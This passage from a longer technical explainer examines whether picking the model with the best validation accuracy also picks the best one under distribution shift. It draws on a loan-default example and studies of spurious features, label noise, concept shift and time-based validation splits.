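A probability of 0.64 is not much better than a coin toss, but the expected loss in accuracy from choosing the wrong model is also modest. With a gap of 1 point, tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1.2 points, and choosing by validation accuracy reduces it by half a point. The regret grows with the number of candidates that have similar ID accuracy. Among ten candidates tied on ID accuracy, the best would on average beat a random pick by about 3 points on the target.

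A larger validation set would hardly help. If the two models disagree on 10% of 2,000 validation loans, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.7 points. Allowing for that error lowers the probability only from 0.64 to 0.63, if the lender had no prior view of the gap's size. Most of the uncertainty comes from the models' deviations from the line, which the lender can't learn from more source loans.

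The calculation assumes that the models' deviations are independent. Two similar models probably share much of their deviation, which would make the ID order more reliable and the regret smaller. In the Gaussian model, for example, two classifiers with nearly the same weights deviate by nearly the same amount.

The choice of candidates can also raise or lower a published correlation. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD performance, notes that some earlier studies reported correlations above 0.95 for sets of models with the same architecture. Its own tests mix architectures, which is harder and closer to the choice many analysts face. A correlation is therefore most useful to analysts when it was measured on candidates like their own.

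### Pretrained models and language models

Many candidates are now fine-tuned from a model that someone else pretrained on a large general data set. In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet raised both ID and OOD accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, the fine-tuned models fell on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam they followed a different line, and changing the weight decay, a setting that penalises large parameters, shifted that line again. When candidates lie on different lines, a higher ID score no longer implies a higher OOD score.

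*CNS-Bench* (2025) later tested classifiers on images with gradually increasing changes and also found that ID and OOD accuracy were correlated. Larger models did better on the altered images, but their higher ID accuracy explained the gain. With ID accuracy held fixed, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy in one family of models was −0.358, so size is no reason to override the validation score. The kind of pretraining may be a reason, because in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), models pretrained on images with text took 14 of the top 15 places for OOD accuracy. The best of them reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model pretrained on a large set of images without labels or text.

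In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) compared 44 chest X-ray models across hospitals by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Most of the models were pretrained networks fine-tuned on one American collection. The rank correlation between source and target AUROC was 0.861, 0.869 and 0.887 on three outside collections, but only 0.291 on a fourth. The fourth collection has labels only for pneumonia, while the source score averages over 14 findings, so the low correlation partly reflects this mismatch.

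Even the three good results follow a line less closely than those of 2021. Their correlations on the probit scale were 0.785 to 0.832 ($R^2$ of 0.62 to 0.69). Range restriction applies here too. The 44 models include frozen general-purpose networks with only a small trained layer on top, and differences between these and the fine-tuned models may account for part of the correlation. Within each fine-tuned group, AUROC on one of the outside collections had a standard deviation of only 0.009 to 0.020, so the models differed little in the performance a ranking would have to predict.

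For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families all lay on one accuracy line, both when answering questions about a text and when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper suggests that their pretraining data were more alike than those of image models. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, used the second of these tasks with more varied test sets. They fine-tuned seven models on 128 examples from the MNLI data set, kept the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy, and averaged three runs.

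| Model | MNLI (ID) | SNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 89.0 | 86.8 | 74.7 | 48.6 |
| OLMo2 32B | 87.4 | 81.8 | 53.7 | 66.9 |
| OPT 13B | 87.3 | 83.9 | 71.3 | 48.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.7 | 83.7 | 70.7 | 47.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 81.6 | 72.7 | 65.8 | 46.3 |
| OLMo2 7B | 75.1 | 67.1 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| OLMo2 13B | 61.2 | 56.7 | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| Rank correlation with ID accuracy | | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

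The default rule picks OPT 30B, which has no regret on SNLI or SciTail. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, its regret is 18.3 points and its accuracy is at chance level. The rule fails there because it compares models from different families. Within the OPT family, the models rank in the same order on all three test sets as they do on ID data, though every OPT model is at or below chance on PAWS. Some of the averages are also noisy, since OLMo2 32B's ID accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points across the three runs.

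Boglioni and colleagues then removed the part of each OOD score that ID accuracy explained, and checked whether a checkpoint that did better than expected on one test set also did so on another. They found no stable pattern across models or training sets. A model that did better than expected on one past shift may therefore do worse than expected on the next.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared language models' loss on training or validation text with their loss on other tasks. The two followed a smooth curve, and changing the pretraining data moved the curve more than any other change did. A lower validation loss is therefore better evidence that a model will have a lower loss on other tasks when the models being compared were pretrained on the same data.

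Checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run are harder to choose among by validation accuracy. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B on worked mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had improved substantially, but scores for following instructions had fallen. With longer training, several of the other benchmarks recovered and ended above their starting level. Stopping after the first pass because the mathematics score looked good would have been too early for the other tasks.

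The choice of validation measure also matters. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), Llama and Qwen models learned an arithmetic card game, and the OOD test changed the values of the picture cards. ID loss was flat from about the 50th checkpoint, so it gave no reason to prefer a later one. But OOD accuracy kept rising until about the 140th, even as OOD loss got worse.

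## When the model with the best validation accuracy does worse on shifted data

Choosing by validation accuracy fails when something that makes a candidate better on source data makes it worse on the target. The model that relied on the broker channel was an invented, extreme case. Researchers have found weaker versions of the same problem in real data and traced them to concept shift, spurious features and noisy labels.

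### Concept shift between places

Suppose an analyst trains models on records from one US state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and then uses the best one in a state with lower wages. For 80% of people, the same record implies the same answer in both states. The other 20% have jobs that pay just above the threshold in the first state and just below it in the second. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the first group and, in the source state, on a share $b$ of the second, its accuracies are

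$$\text{acc}_S=0.8a+0.2b,\qquad \text{acc}_T=0.8a+0.2(1-b)$$

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 60% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% | 84% | 72% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 88% | 76% |

Model 2 beats model 1 by four points in the source but loses by four in the target, while model 3 beats model 2 by four points in both. The correlation between source and target accuracy therefore depends on how the candidates differ. Candidates of very different quality differ mostly in $a$, so the line rises. Good candidates may have almost the same $a$ and differ mostly in $b$, in which case the line slopes down.

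Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied real shifts in five tabular data sets, including income prediction across US states. Across 86,000 model configurations, they found that changes in $P(y\mid x)$ were the most common kind of shift, and that these changes weaken the linear relationship between source and target accuracy. This is a reason for the lender to be careful with evidence from images, because a photograph usually contains everything needed to label it, while an income table may have no column for local wages.

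### Spurious features and the choice of checkpoint

A spurious feature can also reverse the order of two models. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove this for linear regression. A version with two features is enough to see why:

$$y=x_1+e,\qquad x_2=y+\alpha n$$

Here $x_1$, $e$ and $n$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The stable feature $x_1$ helps determine $y$. The spurious feature $x_2$ is a noisy copy of $y$, and the amount of noise $\alpha$ differs between source and target. A model that uses only $x_1$ has a mean squared error of 1 everywhere.

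Let $\alpha=1$ in the source. The best model with both features predicts $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, which reduces the source error from 1 to 0.5. Its target error is $\tfrac14(1+\alpha_T^2)$, where $\alpha_T^2$ is the spurious feature's noise variance in the target. At a variance of 2, the error is 0.75 and the spurious feature still helps. Above a variance of 3, the feature increases the error, which reaches 2.5 at a variance of 9. The model with both features has the lower source error in every case.

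To look for such reversals in real data, Teney and colleagues began with Camelyon17 and ten networks that the data set's makers had trained with different seeds. They froze each network except for its last layer and retrained that layer with ten seeds for 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 candidates. They then trained another 24,000 last layers in groups of 24, adding a penalty that pushes the members of a group to rely on different features:

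$$\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the frozen network's output for image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th last layer. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ measures how sensitive that layer's prediction is to each feature in $h$, so the penalty is large when two layers are sensitive to the same features.

Among ordinary candidates built on the same network, the seed made little difference. But among those trained for different numbers of epochs, candidates with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. This held for nearly all ten networks, although the ID accuracies covered only a narrow range. The candidates trained with the penalty covered a wider range and showed both upward and downward trends. Teney and colleagues take this to mean that OOD accuracy peaks and then declines as a model overfits to the source.

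They repeated the search on five more data sets, chosen without knowing what pattern to expect. This time they used standard training methods without the penalty, ran each with ten seeds, and recorded accuracy after every epoch.

| Data set | What changes in the target | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of academic papers, 172 subject categories (Wild-Time) | Later period | Clear trade-off, across epochs and across training methods |
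| Waterbirds, photographs of two types of bird | The usual pairing of bird and background reverses | Inverse, for both fine-tuned networks and linear classifiers on frozen features |
| CivilComments, online comments marked toxic or not | Scored on the worst combination of topic and label | Pronounced trade-off for fine-tuned models, minimal for linear classifiers |
| Yearbook portraits (Wild-Time) | Later period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
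| Hospital readmission records (Wild-Time) | Later period | Mostly positive |

Teney and colleagues show the trade-offs in scatter plots and describe their size in words, but don't tabulate regret. They also highlight the epochs with the best ID score and the best OOD score in each run. The gap in OOD score between these two epochs somewhat overstates the regret, because random error in the OOD score affects which epoch looks best. The three Wild-Time results matter most for choosing a model for future data. One data set shows a clear trade-off, another shows a small one, and the default rule worked well on the third.

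### Why earlier studies missed it

Many studies keep only the checkpoint with the best ID validation score from each training run. These checkpoints have almost the same ID accuracy, so a plot of them can't show how models with lower ID accuracy perform on shifted data.

Teney and colleagues showed this with their own Camelyon17 candidates. They kept only the ordinary ones trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies, and the downward trends disappeared. Pooling the networks contributed to this, because differences in overall OOD accuracy between networks hid the trend within each one.

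They give Spawrious, an image benchmark, as another example. Its makers tuned every method for ID accuracy, reached 98–99% with all of them, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The report was accurate, but the experiment could hardly have shown a correlation when ID accuracy varied so little.

Analysts can make the same mistake. If the lender saves only the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy from each run, it may discard its best model for next year before comparing any models.

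### Noisy labels

Wrong labels in the training data can make a model's reliance on other features much more harmful. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned about 400 networks on a five-class version of FMoW in which 90% of training images followed a fixed pairing of class and world region. In some runs they added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Their OOD images came from the ordinary FMoW test set, which covers later years.

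| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | ID–OOD correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

When they removed the pairing of class and region but kept the noise, the correlation was close to zero. The reversal therefore needed the noise, the spurious feature and a perfect fit together. On handwritten digits whose colour was a spurious feature, the correlation was likewise positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high rates.

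Their explanation uses a linear classifier with weights $\hat w$. A few signal features determine the label, and the rest, the nuisance features, are irrelevant to it. The shift adds a random amount $\delta_i$ to each nuisance feature and leaves the signal features unchanged. They consider an example that the classifier puts in the positive class with a score of at most $C$. A score below zero would put it in the negative class.

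1. The shift changes the score by $\sum_i\hat w_i\delta_i$, summed over the $k$ nuisance features that the classifier uses.
2. Each of those weights has a size of at least $\tau$, and the average shift opposes them by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight. The score therefore falls by at least $k\tau\gamma$ on average.
3. The $\delta_i$ are independent with spread $\sigma$, and no weight is larger than $M$. The random part of the change then has a spread of at most $\sigma M\sqrt k$.
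4. The average fall grows in proportion to $k$ but the random part only in proportion to $\sqrt k$, so for large $k$ the fall almost always exceeds $C$.

This gives a lower bound on the probability that the prediction flips, valid when $k\tau\gamma\ge C$:

$$\Pr(\text{flip})\;\ge\;1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(k\tau\gamma-C)^2}{2k\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, with $\gamma=0.25$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=1$. With 20 nuisance features, the average fall is 0.5, which is too small for the bound to apply. With 100, the average fall is 2.5, and at least 67% of such predictions flip. With 200, at least 98% flip.

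Label noise increases $k$ and the weights. Signal features can't explain a wrong label, so a classifier that fits every training label has to use nuisance features to memorise the wrong ones.

This is also why more data did not improve OOD accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues simulated one signal feature and 299 nuisance features and flipped 20% of the training labels. With more examples, the classifier learned the signal better and ID accuracy rose. But a larger data set also contains more wrong labels, 600 in 3,000 examples compared with 60 in 300. The classifier used more nuisance features to fit them, and OOD accuracy fell. With clean labels, OOD accuracy rose with the amount of data.

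The simulated shift is harsher than most real ones are likely to be. After training each classifier, Sanyal and colleagues moved every nuisance feature by an average of 0.25 in whichever direction lowered that classifier's score. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel. In the example with 100 nuisance features, the average score would typically rise or fall by about 0.25, whereas the simulated shift lowers it by 2.5. In their test, the negative correlation was strongest when the shift directly opposed the weights, and it became positive as the angle between them approached 90 degrees.

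They reply that an exact right angle is very unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough. But a random direction in many dimensions comes very close to a right angle, as in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model. The FMoW experiment is better evidence, because nobody designed its shift to target a particular model. Any network that had learned the pairing of class and region lost accuracy when that pairing no longer held.

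Loan records probably contain noise of this kind even without clerical errors. Some borrowers with a one-in-ten chance of default do default, and a model that fits the training set perfectly has to memorise those outcomes much as it would memorise wrong labels.

### Benchmarks that can't expose spurious features

Many benchmarks show accuracy on the line, which is surprising if spurious features are common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the choice of benchmarks. A shift can expose a model's reliance on spurious features only if it makes those features harmful. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, this requires the feature's correlation with the label to reverse in the target, or its signal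 to become sufficiently weak relative to its noise.

In the regression example, the noise variance has to rise from 1 to more than 3 before the models that use the spurious feature stop scoring best. A benchmark in which it rose only to 2 would contain a real shift in that feature, but those models would still score best.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays that had learned to look for the chest tube doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Testing it on X-rays of untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis, would reveal the problem, but testing it on X-rays from a second hospital would not if most patients with a collapsed lung there also had tubes.

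In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears when their condition holds. A benchmark with a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted data therefore fails the condition, and they call it misspecified. They checked data sets from WILDS and from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed suite, and most of them fail the condition. They recommend looking for data sets that contain a natural intervention, such as a pandemic.

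The test works in only one direction, because a weak correlation does not prove that a benchmark exposes spurious features. A test set drawn from only ten slides, like Camelyon17's, can weaken the correlation by itself.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. Researchers testing a method for removing spurious features learn little from a data set where those features still help. An analyst instead wants to know how often the default rule picks a good model after a real change of hospital or year. For the analyst, a benchmark with accuracy on the line is a case where the rule worked. It would be misleading only if benchmark makers tend to pick milder shifts than those that occur in deployment.

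### Reversed correlations inside a test set

A positive correlation over a whole test set can hide a large group of examples on which the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a search procedure, OODSelect, to find such groups. For each data set they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. The procedure looks for the $S$ examples on which accuracy correlates most negatively with ID accuracy. There are far too many subsets to check, so it gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

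$$\text{corr}\!\left(\text{acc}_{ID},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{OOD}\right)+\lambda\Bigl(S-\sum_j s_j\Bigr)^2$$

The first term is the Pearson correlation between probit-scaled accuracies, and the second keeps the total weight close to $S$. The table gives the largest reported subsets with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower. Each pair of figures is the Pearson correlation followed by the rank correlation.

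| Target data | Full set | Correlation on the full set | Reversed subset | Correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new institution | 71,433 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 / −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 / −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 / 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 / −0.43 |
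| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 / −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 / −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches after training on other styles | 3,929 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 / 0.35 |

The correlation can be negative on 77% of the X-rays and strongly positive on all of them together. For example, if a better ID model lost 2 points on the 77% and gained 15 on the rest, its overall accuracy would rise by about 2 points.

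An obvious worry is that a search through so many subsets, guided by the OOD labels, would find a negative correlation in pure chance. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls:

- **New models.** They selected examples with 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and computed the correlations above on the last 20%. A subset that merely fitted the luck of the first group would not have stayed negative.
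- **New architectures.** A random split can put near-copies of a model on both sides. They therefore also kept whole families apart, for example by selecting with one type of network and testing on another. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion held.
- **Random subsets.** These generally kept the positive correlation of the full set.
- **Hard examples.** The examples that most models got wrong usually gave correlations near zero.
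- **Distant examples.** Subsets chosen for being least like the source images, as measured by a general-purpose image model, often had positive correlations and never showed the reversal that OODSelect found.

These controls make it unlikely that chance explains why models with higher ID accuracy make more mistakes on the selected examples. The cause is less certain. The selected X-rays included more patients with one category of pleural disease, 68% compared with 61% in the full set, but most of the data sets have no such information. Mislabelled test examples could produce some of the same effect, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong.

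The hard-example control is also less convincing at hospital 5 of Camelyon17. The rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 patches that models most often got wrong and 0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose, so selecting for difficulty alone reversed the order of the models even though OODSelect did not. OODSelect minimises the Pearson correlation, but choosing a model depends on rank, and the rank correlation on the selected subset is still positive in two of the table's seven rows.

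The reversal doesn't change the choice for an analyst who cares about average accuracy on data like the full test set, because the correlation there is still positive. It matters if the mix of cases changes or if one group's accuracy is important on its own. For example, a hospital that mainly sees patients like those in the reversed subset could do worse with the model that has the best validation score. Nobody can run OODSelect beforehand, because it needs OOD labels. A natural change in the mix of cases is also unlikely to match a subset that an optimiser chose to be as unfavourable as possible.

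### How common reversal is

The largest survey, *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022), reported no case in which more accurate models were less robust. It evaluated more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks on 172 pairs of ID and OOD data sets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. On others, models with similar ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, every model did badly on the OOD data, or there was no clear trend.

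Teney and colleagues object that this survey compared different architectures and so sampled too little of the range of possible models. The vertical line in their ten-epoch plot supports this objection. The two studies also differ in the kind of choice they apply to. Wenzel and colleagues studied the choice between finished models of different architectures, where validation accuracy was at worst uninformative. Choosing when to stop training, or how strongly to regularise, is closer to what Teney and colleagues studied, where validation accuracy was sometimes misleading.

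The severity of the shift also seems to matter. Teney and colleagues found an inverse pattern in results that Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues published in *Generalized but Not Robust?* (2022). The pattern appeared on three benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another, all with severe shifts. Gokhale and colleagues' question-answering experiments, which had milder shifts, showed a positive correlation.

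Nobody has a good estimate of how often reversal happens, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. In the preprint of the OODSelect paper, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of aggregation, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it "can be" one. The evidence suggests that reversal is rare across candidates of widely varying quality, but that small reversals among the best candidates, or among the checkpoints of one run, are common enough to plan for.

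### Warning signs in source data

The lender cannot tell from its old loans whether a reversal will happen, but it can check for conditions that make one more likely. The easiest check is training accuracy. If a candidate fits every training label and a manual review of a few hundred records finds that 5% are mislabelled, the candidate has memorised errors. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, early stopping and stronger regularisation restored a positive correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, so versions trained that way are worth including among the candidates.

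Another check is to shuffle one feature across the validation loans and measure how far accuracy falls, which shows how much the model depends on that feature. In the two-feature example, shuffling the broker channel would cut model B's accuracy from 90% to 50%. Someone who knows the business would have to judge whether brokers will keep bringing in the same kinds of applicant.

It also helps to check how often close candidates disagree. Two models with accuracies of 90% and 89% may disagree on as few as 1% of the validation loans or as many as 21%. If they disagree on 1%, their predictions are nearly identical, and the choice hardly matters unless the shift makes them disagree more. If they disagree on 21%, they have no errors in common, so they probably rely on different features and could differ widely in accuracy next year.

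The lender can also compare candidate models within regions, loan types or sales channels. If the model with the best overall accuracy is clearly worse in one large group, growth in that group's share of applications could reverse the ranking. If the records include dates or places, the lender can fit the same kind of model separately to each period or region and compare the predictions for identical applications, which gives a rough indication of past concept shift.

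A lender that finds any of these signs should keep some candidates with slightly lower validation accuracy, such as earlier checkpoints and models trained without the suspect feature. Storing them takes few resources, and the lender can't test them on past shifts after deleting them.

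## Splitting past data by time to imitate the future

If its records are dated, the lender can test how it would choose a model using past data. It picks an earlier month, trains the candidate models on loans made before that month, and scores them on loans made after it. This tests the models under a real shift, which a random split doesn't do. The results are informative only if past shifts resemble the next one.

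### Four procedures

Analysts often combine these procedures. The timelines assume 36 months of labelled loans.

| Procedure | Timeline, in months |
|---|---|
| Latest-period hold-out | Train on 1–30, validate on 31–36 |
| Rolling-origin evaluation | Train on 1–18, validate on 19–24; train on 1–24, validate on 25–30; train on 1–30, validate on 31–36 |
| Gap equal to the horizon, here six months | Train on 1–24, skip 25–30, validate on 31–36 |
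| Refitting after the choice | Choose a candidate with any of these splits, then train it again on 1–36 |

A latest-period hold-out keeps candidates from training on examples from the validation period. In a random split, loans from the same week end up in both the training and validation sets. If a factory closes and its workers start to default, a candidate can learn this from the training loans and use it to predict the validation loans. When it predicts next year's defaults, it won't have trained on any loans from that year.

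On *Aeolus*, a data set of flight delays (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a simple neural network had an AUROC of 0.645 on randomly chosen test flights and 0.600 on later ones. AutoInt, a more elaborate network, scored 0.671 and 0.623. The paper attributes the gap between the two test sets to leakage, though later flights may also be harder to predict. AutoInt led by about the same margin on both, so a random test set would have exaggerated both networks' scores without changing which one was chosen.

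A random split is sometimes the right choice. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) describes two analysts with the same payment records. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so her unlabelled cases come from the same period as her labelled ones, and a time-based split would make her model look worse than it is. The other wants to block fraud as it happens, so needs a time-based split.

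Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the hold-out at several cut-off dates, called origins, so that the result depends less on any one period. The training window can grow, as in the table, or slide forward at a fixed length. At each origin, the analyst also has to recompute scaling, averages and other derived features from earlier records only, or later information can leak in through them. For example, *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) uses each airport's past delay rate as a model input and calculates it from flights on earlier days.

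Results from a single hold-out period can mislead. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) predicted daily levels of airborne particles at a station in Elche, Spain. They measured skill, the proportional reduction in error compared with assuming that the latest level will persist. In a single test on 2023, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had a skill of 0.231 to 0.299 at one to seven days ahead. When forecasts were made from 47 monthly starting points from 2020 to 2023, its average skill one day ahead was −0.192, and it was clearly positive only from five days ahead. SARIMA, a classical seasonal model, had positive average skill at every step from one to seven days ahead.

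The reversal in the paper's title is less certain than it sounds, because García Crespi and colleagues ran the single split only for XGBoost. Also, at the earliest forecast origins, the models had just three years of patchy training data, which may have hurt XGBoost more than SARIMA.

A gap between the training and validation data equal to the horizon excludes labels that would not have been available yet. If outcomes take six months to appear, a lender choosing a model at the end of month 30 would know the outcomes of loans only up to month 24. A backtest that trains on loans from months 25–30 therefore uses information from the future. It also puts the validation loans closer in time to the training loans than the real target loans will be. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of neural recordings, uses the first 40% of each evaluation session for training, the next 20% for validation and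 the last 40% for testing. Scores dropped sharply from validation to test in nearly all sessions.

Refitting gives the chosen model the newest data, which the hold-out kept from it, but doesn't prevent leakage. The lender can't score the refitted model on months 31–36, because the model has trained on them. The lender also has no validation data left to decide when to stop training, so it has to reuse the number of epochs or trees from the earlier runs.

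### Random and time-based test sets in TabReD

For the TabReD data sets, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-based splits by sliding a window through the data, and three random splits of the same sizes. They compared XGBoost with three neural networks: a plain MLP, MLP-PLR, which adds a richer encoding of numerical features, and TabR, which looks up similar training rows before it predicts. They averaged each result over 15 seeds.

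For six data sets, XGBoost's lead over the MLPs was smaller on time-based test sets than on random ones, most clearly for MLP-PLR. TabR looked better on the random test sets, where it beat the plain MLP on two data sets and XGBoost on Weather. Scores generally varied more between runs on the time-based test sets.

Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees like XGBoost may exploit leakage in random splits. TabR probably does worse on time-based splits because similar rows are less useful when they are old. The experiment can't separate leakage from other effects of time, because the random splits also changed the training data. In the main benchmark, which uses only time-based splits, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, MLP-PLR 3.8, the plain network 5.0 and TabR 6.0. An analyst relying on random test sets would therefore have been right to favor XGBoost but would have overrated TabR.

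### Where to put the validation data

TabReD's standard split uses the rows just before the test period for validation and the earlier rows for training. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the test period fixed and varied only how they split the data before it. To their surprise, splitting that data randomly gave better test results than the standard split.

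To find out why, they compared four splits, using MLP-PLR, TabM (which averages many small networks) and ModernNCA (which looks up similar rows, like TabR). On 36 months of data with six-month validation blocks, the splits would look like this, with the test period starting in month 37:

| Split | Train | Validate | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1–24 | 31–36 | 25–30 |
| (b) | 7–30 | 31–36 | 1–6 |
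| (c) | 1–24 | 25–30 | 31–36 |
| (d) | 7–30 | 1–6 | 31–36 |

In each of three comparisons, the splits differ in only one way. The percentages are average improvements over split (c), in AUROC or root mean squared error, across the eight data sets.

- **Training lag** is the time between the training data and the test period. Splits (a) and (b) validate on the same months, but (b) trains on later ones and did 1.62% better.
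- **Validation bias** is the difference between two distances, from training to validation data and from training to test data. Splits (a) and (c) train on the same months. In (c) the validation data follow immediately, although the test period is a year away, and (a) did 0.59% better.
- **Direction** is whether validation comes before or after training. Splits (b) and (d) train on the same months, but (d) validates on earlier data and did 0.91% worse.

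Training on later data helped more than validating on earlier data hurt. Cai and Ye therefore recommend validating on the oldest data (here, months 1–6) and training on everything after them (months 7–36). Across 11 methods, this improved test performance by 2.18% over the standard split, and a random split improved it by 2.17%. The standard deviation rose by 16.7% with their split and by 154% with the random one. The comparison of standard deviations somewhat favours their split, because the random split's figure includes differences between three random divisions as well as between seeds.

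The gains also varied widely across data sets, which the averages don't show. In the published scores, Sberbank Housing accounts for about three quarters of the 1.62%, and Ecom Offers accounts for nearly all the rest. On the other six data sets, training on later data improved the results by about 0.04% on average. For the loan-default data set, the gain was 0.1% to 0.3%.

The Sberbank Housing and Ecom Offers data sets have some of the most uneven spreads of rows over time. Cai and Ye gave each block the same number of rows, not the same number of months, so the blocks could cover very different lengths of time. A lender with a steady flow of loans may therefore gain much less than 1.62% from training on later data.

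Cai and Ye use their split again in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), so scores on TabReD are no longer directly comparable between papers. CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, has an AUROC on Ecom Offers of 0.5596 in the TabReD paper and 0.6242 in *Feature-aware Modulation*, though differences in preprocessing may explain part of the gap.

### Why the two results are compatible

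Rubachev and colleagues argue for time-based splits, and their TabReD experiment is about the test set, which has to come from a later period to show how a model will do in the future. Cai and Ye's test data also comes from a later period in all their splits, and they got better results when they chose the validation set at random rather than by time.

The result also concerns final test performance, and part of the gain comes from fresher training data rather than better ranking of candidates. The model chosen with a random split has trained on rows from right up to the cut-off, whereas the one chosen with the standard split has never trained on the latest block. The lender could get the benefit of fresher data by refitting the chosen model with that block included, whichever split it used to choose.

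Two pairs of splits, (a) with (c) and (b) with (d), share their training data, so they give the cleanest evidence about how to choose a model. In both pairs, the later validation block led to the better model. This supports choosing a model on the latest data and then refitting it on all the data, though the evidence is not strong because Ecom Offers accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference in the second pair. Cai and Ye did not test that combination.

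### When validating backwards is justified

Validating on the oldest data makes sense if shifts over equal intervals are similar, so that going six months back is as hard for a model as going six months forward. Cai and Ye support this assumption with heatmaps of the distance between data from different dates. Their regular diagonal stripes mean that data from dates equally far apart in time differ by similar amounts. But the distance they used, maximum mean discrepancy with a linear kernel, compares only averages and can miss concept shift.

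Backward validation can fail when there is a trend, even if the shift is perfectly regular. Suppose the broker channel has steadily become a weaker predictor. Model B relies on it, and its accuracy has fallen by 4 percentage points every half-year, from 95% in months 1–6 to 75% in months 31–36. Model A's accuracy has stayed at 80%.

| Validation data | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 80% | 95% | B |
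| Random loans from all 36 months | 80% | 85% | B |
| Months 31–36 | 80% | 75% | A |

If the trend continues, B will be right 71% of the time in the next half-year, so choosing it has a regret of 9 points. The shift is equally large in both directions, but it helps B in one and hurts it in the other. Similar distances are therefore not enough for backward validation, because the candidate that does best on older data must also do best on newer data.

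Seasons cause a different problem. If months 1–6 run from January to June and the model will be used from July to December, the oldest block covers the wrong half of the year. The latest block can too, so the lender has to check the calendar whichever block it uses. After a sudden change, such as a new loan policy in month 20, the oldest block describes conditions that no longer exist.

### Larger training sets

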